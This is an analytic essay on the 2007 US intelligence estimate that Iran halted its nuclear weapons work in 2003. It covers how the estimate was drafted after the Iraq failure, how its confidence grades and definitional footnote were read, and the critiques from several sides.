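# The 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iran's nuclear weapons work: how a graded finding was made, read and used

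## Iran's nuclear program and US intelligence before 2007

On 3 December 2007 the United States government published the summary of a classified report on Iran by its intelligence agencies. In the opening sentence, the agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003. In May 2005 they had stated, also with high confidence, that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. The 2007 report was a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most authoritative joint written judgment. The government has released only its summary, called the key judgments. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton 2013), a case study published by the CIA, reprints the summary in full.

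A footnote to the opening sentence defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret work on uranium. This definition excluded the uranium enrichment that Iran reported to international inspectors and called peaceful. The exclusion mattered for reasons of physics and treaty law.

### Fissile material and weaponization

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. There are two practical kinds, highly enriched uranium and plutonium.

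Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238 and only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction, according to the Office of Nuclear Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025). Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. A plant converts the uranium into a gas and feeds it through centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that drive the slightly heavier uranium-238 outward. One centrifuge achieves very little, so engineers link many of them into cascades. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched, and any of it can be used in a weapon. Weapon builders usually choose 90 percent or more, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons*, because the warhead then needs less uranium and can be smaller.

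The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material, and most of the work comes early. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To raise that share to 5 percent, a plant has to remove 860 atoms of uranium-238. Removing another 105 raises it to 20 percent, and about 27 more raises it to 90 percent. (This assumes that no uranium-235 is lost with the waste, though in real plants some always is.) The effort required isn't exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but it follows a similar curve. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, estimates in *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019) that reaching 5 percent takes 70 percent of the effort. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that reaching 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the work needed to get to weapons grade. So a country with a large stock of reactor fuel, and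 the centrifuges that made it, has already done most of the work of making bomb material.

Reactors make plutonium when uranium-238 in their fuel absorbs neutrons. Chemists then separate the plutonium from the spent fuel, a step known as reprocessing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programs, assumes that eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for a first bomb. Heavy-water reactors suit this route because they can run on unenriched uranium.

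Weaponization, the remaining job, is the design and engineering work that turns fissile material into a working device. It usually takes less time than producing the material. Treverton describes designing the weapon as a well-understood engineering chore, and holds that the accumulation of fissile material would determine how fast Iran could build one. US agencies had reasoned the same way about Iraq in 2002. They judged that Iraq could build a bomb within several months to a year if it got fissile material from abroad, but probably not until 2007 to 2009 if it had to make its own. Nobody ever tested those figures. Still, if weaponization is the shorter job, a country can stop it for years, keep enriching, and lose little time, provided it resumes the design work before the uranium is ready.

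### What the treaty forbids and what inspectors check

The governing law is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* of 1968. It recognizes as nuclear-weapon states the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek or receive help in making them. The treaty does not define "manufacture", which leaves open how much design work a state may do before it breaks the promise. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy for states that comply with Article II, though the treaty never uses the word "enrichment".

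Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, the reporting and inspection duties by which the IAEA verifies that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Iran ratified the treaty in 1970 and concluded its safeguards agreement in 1974, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). Such agreements require a government to declare its entire inventory of certain nuclear materials, along with the related facilities.

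Safeguards inspectors track nuclear material, so they have very little to measure when an engineer models a warhead on a computer or tests explosives without uranium. Other governments therefore had to rely much more on their intelligence services for information about weaponization than about enrichment.

Even for nuclear material, inspectors under the original system could verify what a state declared but were poorly equipped to find what it had not declared. Iraq and North Korea exposed this large gap in the early 1990s. The IAEA's *Additional Protocol* traces the history of the remedy, a supplementary agreement that the agency's board approved in model form in 1997. A state that adopts it must provide information about and access to every part of its fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste. The state also reports fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material and the manufacture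 of sensitive equipment. Inspectors may enter any building on a nuclear site at 2 or 24 hours' notice and take environmental samples elsewhere. States join voluntarily but are bound by the protocol once it is in force. Because its measures center on the fuel cycle, the protocol is far more useful for finding a hidden centrifuge plant than a design office.

### From Natanz to the resumption of enrichment

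Iran's nuclear program began under the shah, with American help. A 1974 US estimate concluded that if the shah lived into the mid-1980s and other countries went ahead with nuclear weapons, there was "no doubt Iran will follow suit". Rumors of a weapons effort circulated in the mid-1980s and again in the 1990s. In 1992 Iran let IAEA inspectors visit every site they chose, and the inspectors reported nothing inconsistent with peaceful use.

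In August 2002 an exile opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed two undisclosed sites: an enrichment facility at Natanz and a heavy-water production plant at Arak. Enrichment can produce uranium for a bomb, and heavy-water reactors can produce plutonium for one. Iran's safeguards agreement at that time required it to disclose a new facility only six months before nuclear material went in, so building the sites in secret did not by itself break the agreement. But in June 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had breached it by failing to declare nuclear material, its processing, and the places where it had processed and stored it. In September the agency demanded that Iran correct these failures by the end of October.

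In October 2003 Iran agreed with France, Germany and Britain to cooperate with the IAEA, suspend enrichment, and sign and implement the Additional Protocol. The three countries affirmed Iran's right to a civil nuclear program. Iran signed the protocol on 18 December and observed its terms for about two years, but never ratified it.

In November 2003, between the deal and the signature, the IAEA issued a report listing Iran's repeated failures to report nuclear material and activities. The agency said it had "no evidence" that the undeclared material and activities were related to a weapons program. Four years later, the US estimate stated with high confidence that Iranian military entities had been working on nuclear weapons until the autumn of 2003. If the estimate is right, the inspectors were examining the program's enrichment work but could not yet see its weapons work.

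The arrangement broke down gradually. In November 2004 the IAEA described Iran's breaches as a "pattern of concealment", and the same month Iran renewed its suspension of enrichment in the Paris Agreement with the Europeans. The IAEA's board adopted a resolution against Iran in September 2005. Iran resumed its declared centrifuge enrichment in January 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions later that year.

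### What a National Intelligence Estimate is

The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence, is responsible for these estimates. Policymakers or Congress may request one, or the Council may start one itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* describes the usual process. The Council circulates terms of reference that set the questions and assign the drafting. One or more analysts write a draft, which representatives of the agencies review line by line. The agency heads consider the result, and the approved text goes to the president, senior policymakers and the intelligence committees of Congress. An agency that disagrees can record its view in the text or a footnote. An update that adds new information without reopening the whole question is called a memorandum to holders.

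All this gives an estimate its standing as the government's position, but it adds less evidence than a reader might expect. A 2004 review by senior intelligence officials, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, found that estimates rarely contain new analysis, because the analysts who draft an estimate usually wrote the earlier papers it draws on. When a dozen agencies agree, they may all be relying on the same few reports.

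### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In 2002, during the debate over war with Iraq, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for an immediate estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. US intelligence agencies delivered one about four weeks later, on 1 October.

The Iraq estimate listed its confidence levels, which the Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reproduces from the version the White House released in July 2003. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and that it was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs. They also had high confidence that they were not detecting portions of those programs. They had moderate confidence that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009.

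After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, the team that searched for the weapons, found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild a nuclear weapons capability after 1991. It found no stockpiles of biological agent and no substantial stocks of chemical weapons, although the prewar estimate had said Iraq probably held 100 to 500 tons of chemical weapons. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential inquiry that reported in 2005, concluded that almost the only thing the agencies got right was that Iraq had missiles of forbidden range. The high-confidence claim that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons was false, and the part of the moderate-confidence judgment that Iraq had no nuclear weapon was true, though so few judgments prove little about confidence levels in general.

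The error about Iraq's nuclear program came from misidentifying aluminum tubes. Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength tubes, and most agencies took them for centrifuge parts. The tubes matched the dimensions and material of those in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts discounted this match by asking whether the tubes *could* work in a centrifuge, and they dismissed Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story. The WMD Commission observed that such a theory could hardly be disproved, since analysts counted facts on either side in its favor. The classified text included two dissents. The Energy Department's experts judged that the tubes probably had nothing to do with the nuclear program. The State Department's intelligence bureau went further and found no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive effort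 to acquire nuclear weapons.

Nearly all the information about Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons plants came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

The commission considered the analysts' suspicion of Iraq reasonable. They had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear progress before. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, and after the Gulf War they learned that it had been much closer than almost anyone expected. The commission faulted them for letting their suspicion harden into a presumption, so that they in effect demanded proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons, and for not telling policymakers how thin the evidence was. It found no sign that political pressure had changed the judgments. The Senate committee had reached a similar verdict on the evidence in July 2004. *Iraq Intelligence Failures*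 (Kerr 2004) reported the committee's finding that the main judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it.

### The May 2005 assessment of Iran

The presidential commission had also looked at Iran and, according to the Arms Control Association, acknowledged that US intelligence on Iran was not much better than it had been on Iraq. Within two months of the commission's report, the agencies finished a new assessment of Iran's nuclear program.

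David Gordon, then acting chair of the National Intelligence Council, commissioned an estimate on Iran's weapons programs in January 2005, according to the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis in Arms Control Wonk's *NIE on Iran's WMD Programs* (2007). It was a memorandum to holders, meaning that it updated an older estimate rather than rethinking the question from the start. The Iran specialist Shahram Chubin had suggested that the estimate might be "tainted", with its late date for an Iranian bomb intended to make room for diplomacy. Lewis found no evidence for this, and officials had told a reporter at the time that the Council had started the work on its own initiative.

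The agencies concluded that Iran was determined to have nuclear weapons, whatever it had promised under treaties and however hard other countries pressed it. They had high confidence in this judgment, though they did not think Iran's position was fixed. They judged, with only moderate confidence, that Iran was unlikely to make a weapon before the early to middle part of the next decade. The *Washington Post* reported the timetable that August as five to ten years.

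The two judgments rested on different kinds of evidence. The timetable could draw on inspectors' observations of Iran's trouble with its centrifuges, and Lewis thinks it did. The agencies placed higher confidence in their judgment of Iran's intent, which inspectors could not measure. Treverton quotes a line from the same assessment that pairs Iran's nearly two decades of clandestine enrichment work with the conclusion that it sought nuclear weapons. Inferring intent from concealment had misled the agencies on Iraq, although Iran's hidden enrichment plant did exist. The agencies later judged that Iran had halted its weapons program about a year and a half before this assessment.

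## How the estimate was produced

### The request and the June draft

The National Intelligence Council decided in late 2006 to write a new estimate on Iran. Treverton reports that Iran was making progress with enrichment and that some of the information behind the 2005 assessment was already several years old. The council's chairman, Thomas Fingar, had represented the State Department's intelligence bureau in the 2002 work on Iraq and entered the bureau's dissent on Iraq's nuclear program.

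Congress also wanted an estimate, because some members feared that the administration was preparing for war with Iran. They wrote a demand for a "comprehensive" estimate into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2007. The deadline was early 2007, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007). The Congressional Research Service notes that the act required a classified text and asked for an unclassified summary, so far as the protection of sources allowed. In *Remarks and Q&A by the Deputy Director of National Intelligence For Analysis*, Fingar (2008) said he knew of no earlier case in which Congress had put such a demand into law. The agencies objected because legislators who dictate the questions can also hint at the answers they want. To keep the task manageable, the Council split it into three estimates.

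Fingar received a near-final draft on the nuclear program in early June 2007. He said it confirmed the 2005 view somewhat more clearly. According to the investigative journalist Gareth Porter, who later interviewed Fingar, he told a House committee in July that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, repeating the 2005 wording exactly.

Fingar has given two different accounts of how closely the drafters had examined the old evidence by then. In his 2008 speech he said that they let no earlier judgment stand unchallenged. He told Porter that earlier estimates had almost become "sacred texts", and that going back to the original information "simply wasn't done". The accounts could both be true if the full re-examination began only after June, but in the speech he seems to place it earlier. The draft fits the account he gave Porter better. Robert Walpole, who had led a 2001 estimate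 on Iran, pointed out to Fingar that the agencies had no new evidence on weaponization, though they used to have a relatively large amount, yet the drafters still repeated the old conclusion.

### Rules made after Iraq

By 2007 the Council was working under new procedures, most of them adopted in response to specific failures in the Iraq estimate. After Curveball, the heads of the main collecting agencies had to submit formal assessments of the strengths, weaknesses and overall credibility of the sources behind an estimate's critical judgments. These agencies included the CIA's clandestine service, which runs spies, and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications. The clandestine service also checked each draft for sources that it had withdrawn or that someone had seriously questioned.

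Every estimate now included a box that explained phrases such as "we judge" and the difference between likelihood and confidence. The agencies' representatives assigned a confidence level to each key judgment.

The new rules also gave dissent more prominence. In 2002 the government had published a white paper on Iraq that left out the dissents in the classified estimate. Drafters now had to include disagreements in the key judgments and explain them, and any public version had to match the secret one. The Iran estimate records two disagreements. The State Department's bureau thought Iran would need more time to make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb than the other agencies expected. The Energy Department and the Council itself had only moderate confidence that Iran had halted its *entire* weapons program. Fingar said he saw fewer disagreements once analysts had to explain their reasons,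 because some changed their minds after hearing the other side's argument.

Another rule, in Intelligence Community Directive 203, required analysts to call attention to any assessment that had changed. The directive, a set of analytic standards, took effect on 21 June 2007, a few weeks after the draft reached Fingar. In early June there had been no important change to flag.

### New intelligence and the search for deception

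The draft was ready for final approval by the agency heads when new information halted the process. Fingar partly credited this information to a reform in how analysts requested intelligence. Analysts used to request everything, but the reform limited them to three requests (five for China). For each one, they had to say which question it would answer and where collectors might find the information. *Lessons of Iraq Aided Intelligence on Iran* (Warrick and Pincus, 2007) also reported a surge in clandestine collection inside Iran.

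Fingar said the new material was voluminous, came from several sources, and included hundreds of names and a great deal of technical detail. The drafters brought in specialists from the nuclear weapons laboratories. They tested the new reports against what they already believed, then reexamined the old reports in light of the new ones. After a couple of months they realized that a central judgment might change, and they began to warn officials. Fingar and Vann Van Diepen, the national intelligence officer in charge of the estimate, had to explain the delay to members of Congress who were unhappy about it.

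The analysts worried especially that Iran had planted the information. Linzer and Warrick (2007), in *US Finds That Iran Halted Nuclear Arms Bid in 2003*, reported a long internal debate that summer over whether intercepted conversations were reliable. The drafters added an annex of alternative hypotheses about what the new information meant, and Fingar said that they considered almost a dozen explanations. He told Porter that White House officials were openly skeptical, and the team spent several weeks on the possibility of deception.

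About two weeks before the key judgments came out, analysts defended their rejection of the deception theory to Vice President Dick Cheney and other senior officials in the White House situation room, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in emptywheel's *Dick Vetted the Intelligence Two Weeks Ago* (2007). One participant called it "a pretty vivid exchange", according to the copy of the report on Middle East Transparent. Michael Hayden, then CIA director, later said that he kept Fingar and Van Diepen in his office for several afternoons and told them to prove their case, and that they did.

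Deception also seems less likely because Iran has always denied having a weapons program, and it would have had to admit to one in any forgery meant to relieve the pressure. Deception is still possible, since a government that expected an air strike might have thought the admission worthwhile.

The weeks spent on this question left less time to reconsider Iran's intentions. Fingar told Porter that the new information should have prompted "a real deep rethink of intentions", and that the team never did one. One example he gave was whether the halt had anything to do with Saddam Hussein. Yet the agencies stated with high confidence that Iran had halted the program primarily because of international scrutiny and pressure following the exposure of its undeclared nuclear work. The American invasion of Iraq, a few months before the halt, is an obvious rival explanation, and by Fingar's account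 the team hadn't worked through it. That makes high confidence in the cause much harder to defend than high confidence in the halt.

The estimate ran to 140 pages with almost 1,500 source notes, though Fingar later gave its length as 120 pages. More than a hundred people worked on it, and it covered reporting up to 31 October 2007. Fingar had his analytic standards staff review the draft independently before it went to the agency heads. The estimate took about a year to produce, compared with about four weeks for the Iraq estimate.

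### The meeting of 27 November

The National Intelligence Board, made up of the agency heads and chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Michael McConnell, met to approve the text on 27 November. The members began by deciding not to declassify any of it. In October, McConnell had made it general policy to keep key judgments secret. Two weeks before the meeting, he explained to journalists that he didn't want young analysts to write with a public debate in mind. The board therefore reviewed the text as a document for senior officials who already knew the subject.

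The members thought the draft mostly confirmed earlier estimates, with the halt as the one major exception. They considered the halt so important that they put it in the opening sentence, directly before the judgment that Iran was at a minimum keeping the option of nuclear weapons open.

Treverton attributes this order to the Council's own rules, but his account of the meeting suggests that the directive only called for analysts to point out a changed judgment, and that the board chose to do so in the most prominent place. The order of sentences had long mattered to the people who wrote estimates. Paul Pillar, a regional analyst who took part in the 2001 estimate on Iran, told Porter that the two sides had negotiated over the order and that the winners got the first two sentences.

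The choice made sense for the intended readers, who knew the 2005 assessment and knew that enrichment was continuing. But a rule that favors what has changed gives less prominence to the most important facts whenever they have stayed the same. Enrichment would determine how soon Iran could have a bomb, and Treverton observes that this point appears nowhere in the key judgments. John Bolton, the former ambassador to the United Nations, asked whether McConnell really believed that the first sentence was the estimate's most important point, and if not, why it came first. Treverton calls Bolton's criticism "overheated but not wrong".

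President Bush received a briefing on 28 November, and Congress received the estimate on 1 December. That weekend Bush decided to publish the key judgments after all. Stephen Hadley, his national security adviser, later said the drafters would have written them very differently if they had been writing for the public.

### The published evidence for the halt

Officials speaking on the record have described the new intelligence only in general terms. Fingar spoke of its volume and its several sources, and Bush called it a "great discovery", but the White House refused to discuss the details. Almost everything more specific comes from anonymous officials who spoke to newspapers.

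The fullest account appeared in the *New York Times* three days after the estimate was published. According to AFP's summary, *Iran intel turnabout hinged on military notes* (2007), US intelligence had obtained notes of deliberations in which some Iranian military officials objected angrily to a late-2003 decision that had stopped engineers from designing a nuclear warhead for a missile. Other intelligence, including intercepted conversations, corroborated the notes. The *Washington Post* reported intercepted calls between military commanders, and the *Los Angeles Times* reported a "journal or diary" kept by an Iranian involved in managing the program. The notes and the journal may be the same document. All three newspapers quoted anonymous officials, who may all have been describing one file, so their reports do not amount to three independent confirmations.

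According to a press summary in Daily Alert, some people in the agencies were not fully convinced that the notes showed a halt to every part of the program. The Energy Department and the Council expressed the same doubt in the estimate's key judgments.

### The charge that the authors wanted to prevent a war

Critics of the estimate soon criticized the people who wrote it. *Policy Disruption by NIE* (2008), published by FPRI, an American foreign policy institute, linked the document to a "relentless guerrilla campaign" by intelligence analysts against the president's policies. An editorial in The New York Sun scorned the "intelligence bureaucrats" who had failed to foresee the attacks of September 2001. Hayden recalled that Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official under Bush, and two or three others blamed Van Diepen and Fingar by name. Bush wrote that he hoped the analysts hadn't been trying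 to influence policy.

Fingar replied in The American Interest's *It's Complicated* (2013) that preventing the use of force "was never an objective or even a consideration". He denied being the author and pointed out that the board that approved the estimate included presidential appointees and current or former generals and admirals. He argued that anyone who wanted to slant it would have had to control several independent agencies. His argument is more convincing against a plot by two men than against a shared bias, because the agencies drew on the same reports.

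He also cited an anonymous annual survey of about 20,000 analysts, which typically turned up fewer than a dozen reports of attempted political pressure, none of it successful. But the survey covered pressure on analysts to change their judgments, so it would not have revealed any who slanted their judgments without being pressured.

The sequence of events is better evidence that the drafters were not set on stopping a war. In June they had a nearly finished text that repeated the 2005 view, and in July Fingar repeated that view to Congress. They changed the judgment only after the new intelligence arrived, and they spent months trying to discredit that intelligence. Fingar, one of the two men accused of overselling the halt, also told Porter that he had personally dissented and argued for less than high confidence that the halt covered the whole program.

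Later scholars have mostly sided with the analysts on their methods. The publisher's description of *The 2007 Iran Nuclear Estimate Revisited* (Jervis and Wirtz, 2022) credits the analysts with going to "great lengths" to check their sources. The book includes a re-evaluation by Van Diepen and an essay by Fingar, so its verdict comes partly from insiders. Fingar writes in his essay, *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE*, that both critics and defenders argued mostly from three pages of a 140-page analysis.

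Bush also suggested a milder, more believable explanation, that the agencies had tried so hard to avoid repeating their mistake on Iraq that they underestimated Iran. The Star-Advertiser's *Iraq intelligence fiasco hangs over Iran analysis* describes a CIA analyst who had a breakdown after working on Iraq's supposed weapons, moved to Iran's nuclear program, and feared that the agencies would get it wrong again. But analysts afraid to accuse Iran would presumably have softened the claim that it had ever run a weapons program. In 2007 they made that claim with high confidence and, according to Fingar, much greater certainty than before.

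### Porter's opposite criticism

Porter thinks the analysts were far too ready to accuse Iran. In his view, the US estimates on Iran in 2001 and 2005 had the same flaw as the one on Iraq, because specialists in weapons proliferation assumed that a program existed and read ambiguous evidence to fit. Pillar told him that the 2001 conclusion about Iran's intentions was "a matter of inference, not direct evidence". Pillar and other regional analysts had argued that Iran wanted the ability to build a bomb but hadn't decided to build one.

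Porter's best example is a set of telexes that Western intelligence began intercepting in 1990. They contained orders for magnets, a mass spectrometer and other equipment that could be used for enrichment, and carried the telex number of a research center tied to Iran's defense ministry. Analysts took them as evidence of a military program. Porter writes that Iran later gave the IAEA documents showing that the center's head, also a professor, had bought the items for university departments, and that the agency found the equipment in use there. If so, the analysts' mistake closely resembled the one over Iraq's aluminum tubes.

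Porter also believes that the files that reached the CIA in late 2004, supposedly from an Iranian laptop, were forged. They included computer models for fitting what looked like a nuclear warhead into a missile, and the *Washington Post* reported that they formed the "backbone" of the 2005 conclusions. Porter believes they came from a member of the Mujahedeen-e-Khalq, an armed Iranian opposition group. A former German foreign ministry official told him that German intelligence had considered the source "doubtful", and Porter himself found technical errors in the documents. Doubts about the source are a good reason for caution, but they don't prove that the files were forged.

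His criticism is strongest against the estimates made before the new intelligence arrived. In June 2007 the agencies were still ready to repeat their 2005 conclusion, although they later judged that Iran had stopped the weapons work in 2003.

Porter is less persuasive on the final text. He argues that officials revealed how they had obtained the new information but did not tell the press what in it pointed to a weapons program. However, the *New York Times*, citing only unnamed sources, did report the gist, which was that Iranian officials were complaining about an order to stop designing a warhead. Porter also takes Fingar's partial dissent as a sign that the intercepted remarks were not about a government-run program, since Fingar would otherwise have had no reason to doubt that the halt covered everything. That doesn't follow, because an order can stop one team's work and leave an eavesdropper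 unsure about the others. If the complaints were genuine, they were evidence of the program as well as the halt, since the officials were angry that existing work had been stopped.

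## What the key judgments claimed, grade by grade

The published summary of the estimate, the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), contains eight judgments, lettered A to H. Judgment A opens with the sentence on the halt, then makes at least eight other claims about Iran's past work, present activity and motives. The agencies were much more confident in some of these claims than in others.

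### Likelihood and confidence

A box of definitions, required by the Council's new rules, comes directly before the judgments. In it, the drafters distinguish two ideas that people treat as one in ordinary speech. The first, likelihood, is how probable the analysts think a claim is. A chart ranks the words for likelihood from "remote" through "unlikely", "even chance", "probably" and "very likely" to "almost certainly", without giving percentages.

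Analysts use confidence levels to rate the basis for a judgment. High confidence generally means that they have high-quality information, that the question by its nature allows a solid answer, or both. The estimate states that even a high-confidence judgment could be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but too weak or too poorly corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is questionable or fragmentary, or that the analysts have serious concerns about the sources.

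The "and/or" in the definition of high confidence lets one grade cover very different cases. In judgment H, the agencies had high confidence that Iran had the scientific and industrial capacity to build nuclear weapons eventually if it decided to. Anyone who had followed the news about Natanz could have reached that judgment without secret intelligence. The agencies also had high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work, but that judgment depended on secret reporting about a decision Iran had never acknowledged.

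A claim can also rank high on one scale and low on the other. In judgment B the agencies assessed "with low confidence" that Iran had "probably" imported at least some fissile material usable in a weapon. They thought this was more likely than not, but their evidence was poor. The sentence on the halt has a confidence level but no likelihood word. The agencies presumably thought the halt was at least very likely, since they would have qualified "Tehran halted" if they had thought it only slightly more likely than not.

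### The claims and their grades

The table lists the main claims of judgment A separately, in roughly chronological order, and adds the uranium claims from judgments C and F.

| Claim | Grade | Dissent or qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Until fall 2003, Iranian military entities were working under government direction to develop nuclear weapons | High confidence | None |
| Iran halted its nuclear weapons program in fall 2003 | High confidence | A footnote limits the meaning of "nuclear weapons program" |
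| Iran did so mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure | High confidence | Only "probably" later in the same judgment |
| The halt lasted at least several years | High confidence | None |
| The halt covered the entire program | High confidence by implication | Only moderate confidence for the Energy Department and the Council |
| Iran had not restarted the program by mid-2007 | Moderate confidence | None |
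| Iran was at a minimum keeping the option of nuclear weapons open | Moderate-to-high confidence | None |
| Iran did not have a nuclear weapon | Moderate-to-high confidence | None |
| Iran intended, in late 2007, to develop nuclear weapons | "We do not know" | None |
| Iran stopped its covert conversion and enrichment work after the fall 2003 halt and had not resumed it by mid-2007 | "Probably", with no confidence level | None |
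| Iran would probably use covert sites to make highly enriched uranium for a weapon | Moderate confidence | None |
| Late 2009 was the earliest Iran could make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon | Moderate confidence, and "very unlikely" to happen that soon | None |
| Iran would probably be able to make enough sometime in 2010–2015 | Moderate confidence | The State Department's bureau thought it unlikely before 2013; all agencies accepted that it might come after 2015 |

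The drafters gave two of these claims a grade, "moderate-to-high", that their box does not define. It could mean that the evidence was of middling-to-good quality, or it could reflect a compromise between agencies that wanted different grades, and the published text doesn't show which.

The agencies' confidence fell as their claims approached the present. They had high confidence about what Iran did in 2003, moderate confidence about mid-2007, and no view on Iran's intentions at the time of writing. In judgment E they added that they lacked the intelligence to judge confidently whether Iran would maintain the halt indefinitely, or had already set deadlines or conditions for restarting. An official deciding what to do about Iran in December 2007 needed to know about the present, where the estimate was weakest.

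The agencies also had reason to doubt that they would notice a restart. McConnell told senators in February 2008 that Iran would keep any revived design work a closely guarded secret, according to the excerpts in Iran Watch's *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Hearing* (2008). Critics asked how long the agencies would need to discover a restart if they had taken four years to discover the halt. Treverton reports that the Council itself was not sure it would detect a restart quickly.

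For this reason, the arms-control scholars Michael Goodman and Wyn Bowen thought "suspension" might have been the better word (*Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"*, 2008). "Halt" can mean a pause or an end, and many readers took it to mean an end. McConnell later complained to reporters that he had lost count of how often they had written that Iran "cancelled" its program (Iran Watch, *Media Roundtable with National Intelligence Director Mike McConnell (Excerpts)*).

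### Whether the halt was complete

The Energy Department and the Council did not dispute that Iran had stopped some work. Citing gaps in the intelligence, they had only moderate confidence that the halt to "those activities" amounted to a halt to the entire program. They were less sure that Iran had also stopped any work the agencies did not know about.

Few commentators noticed this dissent. Paul Pillar, a former intelligence officer who had worked on the 2001 estimate, called that odd in a discussion transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate and Intelligence Assessment Capabilities* (2007). After the failure over Iraq, many people had said that the government should have listened to the Energy Department about the aluminum tubes, and in 2007 the same department's doubt about Iran appeared on the first page of the judgments. Being right about the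 tubes didn't make the department right about Iran. But the Council, which had coordinated the estimate, shared the doubt, so it was less sure of a complete halt than the opening sentence suggests.

In Judgment D, the agencies expressed high confidence that since fall 2003 Iran had been running research projects with commercial and conventional military uses, and that some of this work would also be of limited use for nuclear weapons. They evidently counted these projects as outside the nuclear weapons program. A stricter analyst might have counted some of them as part of it, and so found the halt less complete.

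A reader who concluded that Iran had no nuclear weapons program in mid-2007 was combining three claims: that Iran had halted the program, that the halt was complete, and that Iran had restarted nothing. The combination is less certain than any one of them. The following numbers are purely illustrative, because the agencies gave none and because a confidence level is not a probability. Suppose the probability of a halt is 0.9. Suppose that, if there was a halt, the probability that it was complete is 0.7. And suppose that, if there was a complete halt, the probability that Iran had restarted nothing by mid-2007 is 0.75. Then the probability that all three claims are true is

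0.9 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.4725,

or about 0.47, slightly worse than even.

The remaining 0.53 consists of a 0.10 chance that Iran never halted the program, a 0.27 chance (0.9 × 0.3) that it halted only part of it, and a chance of about 0.16 (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.25) that it halted everything and later restarted. The 0.53 total is not the chance that Iran had an active weapons program in 2007, since Iran might have stopped the rest of the work in 2005, for example, without anyone in Washington knowing.

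With higher probabilities of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.9, the result is about 0.73. Even a reader who thought the halt was 95 percent likely would therefore have roughly a one-in-four chance of being wrong about the conclusion that mattered. The drafters warned that "some assessments are built on previous judgments", but they gave no grade for the combined claim.

### The footnote

In the footnote to the opening sentence, the agencies defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design, weaponization, and covert uranium conversion and enrichment. The definition excluded Iran's "declared civil work" on conversion and enrichment.

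For uranium work, the footnote's definition of a nuclear weapons program depended on whether Iran had declared the work, although the technology was the same either way. James Phillips (2008), in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, a critique for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, pointed out that Natanz had begun as a covert facility. Under the footnote's wording, the centrifuge work there could have belonged to the weapons program until its exposure and become civil work once Iran declared it. A government could therefore reduce what counted as its weapons program by reporting some of the work to inspectors.

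The definition is also hard to reconcile with judgment F. If the program included covert enrichment, halting the program meant halting covert enrichment too. Yet the agencies had high confidence that Iran had halted the program, while judging only that the covert uranium work had "probably" stopped. Both judgments can be sound, because confidence and likelihood are different scales, and good evidence can support a "probably". But the whole program can't be more likely to have stopped than one part of it, so reading "high confidence" in the opening sentence as near certainty was inconsistent with judgment F. The agencies may have been thinking mainly of the warhead work when they graded the halt.

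McConnell seems to have wavered on what Iran had halted. In his opening statement to the Senate committee, he listed a covert military effort to produce fissile material among the things Iran had stopped. Later in the same hearing, he said that "the only thing that they've halted" was weapon design. At the press roundtable, he insisted that the estimate had said Iran "halted the design of an implosion warhead", which is narrower than what the agencies wrote.

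### The objection that the definition left out what mattered most

James Schlesinger, who had run the CIA, the Defense Department and the Energy Department, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the "crucial decision, hidden in a footnote" was to exclude Iran's overt enrichment. In the passage excerpted by Daily Alert, he called producing fissile material "the long pole in the tent", meaning the slowest part of building a bomb. He thought the agencies' definition left out the main reason for international alarm. John Bolton, in *There are flaws in the report on Iran*, called the distinction between military and civilian programs "highly artificial", since uranium enrichment serves both, and argued that the civilian program had always posed the main risk of a sudden move to a bomb.

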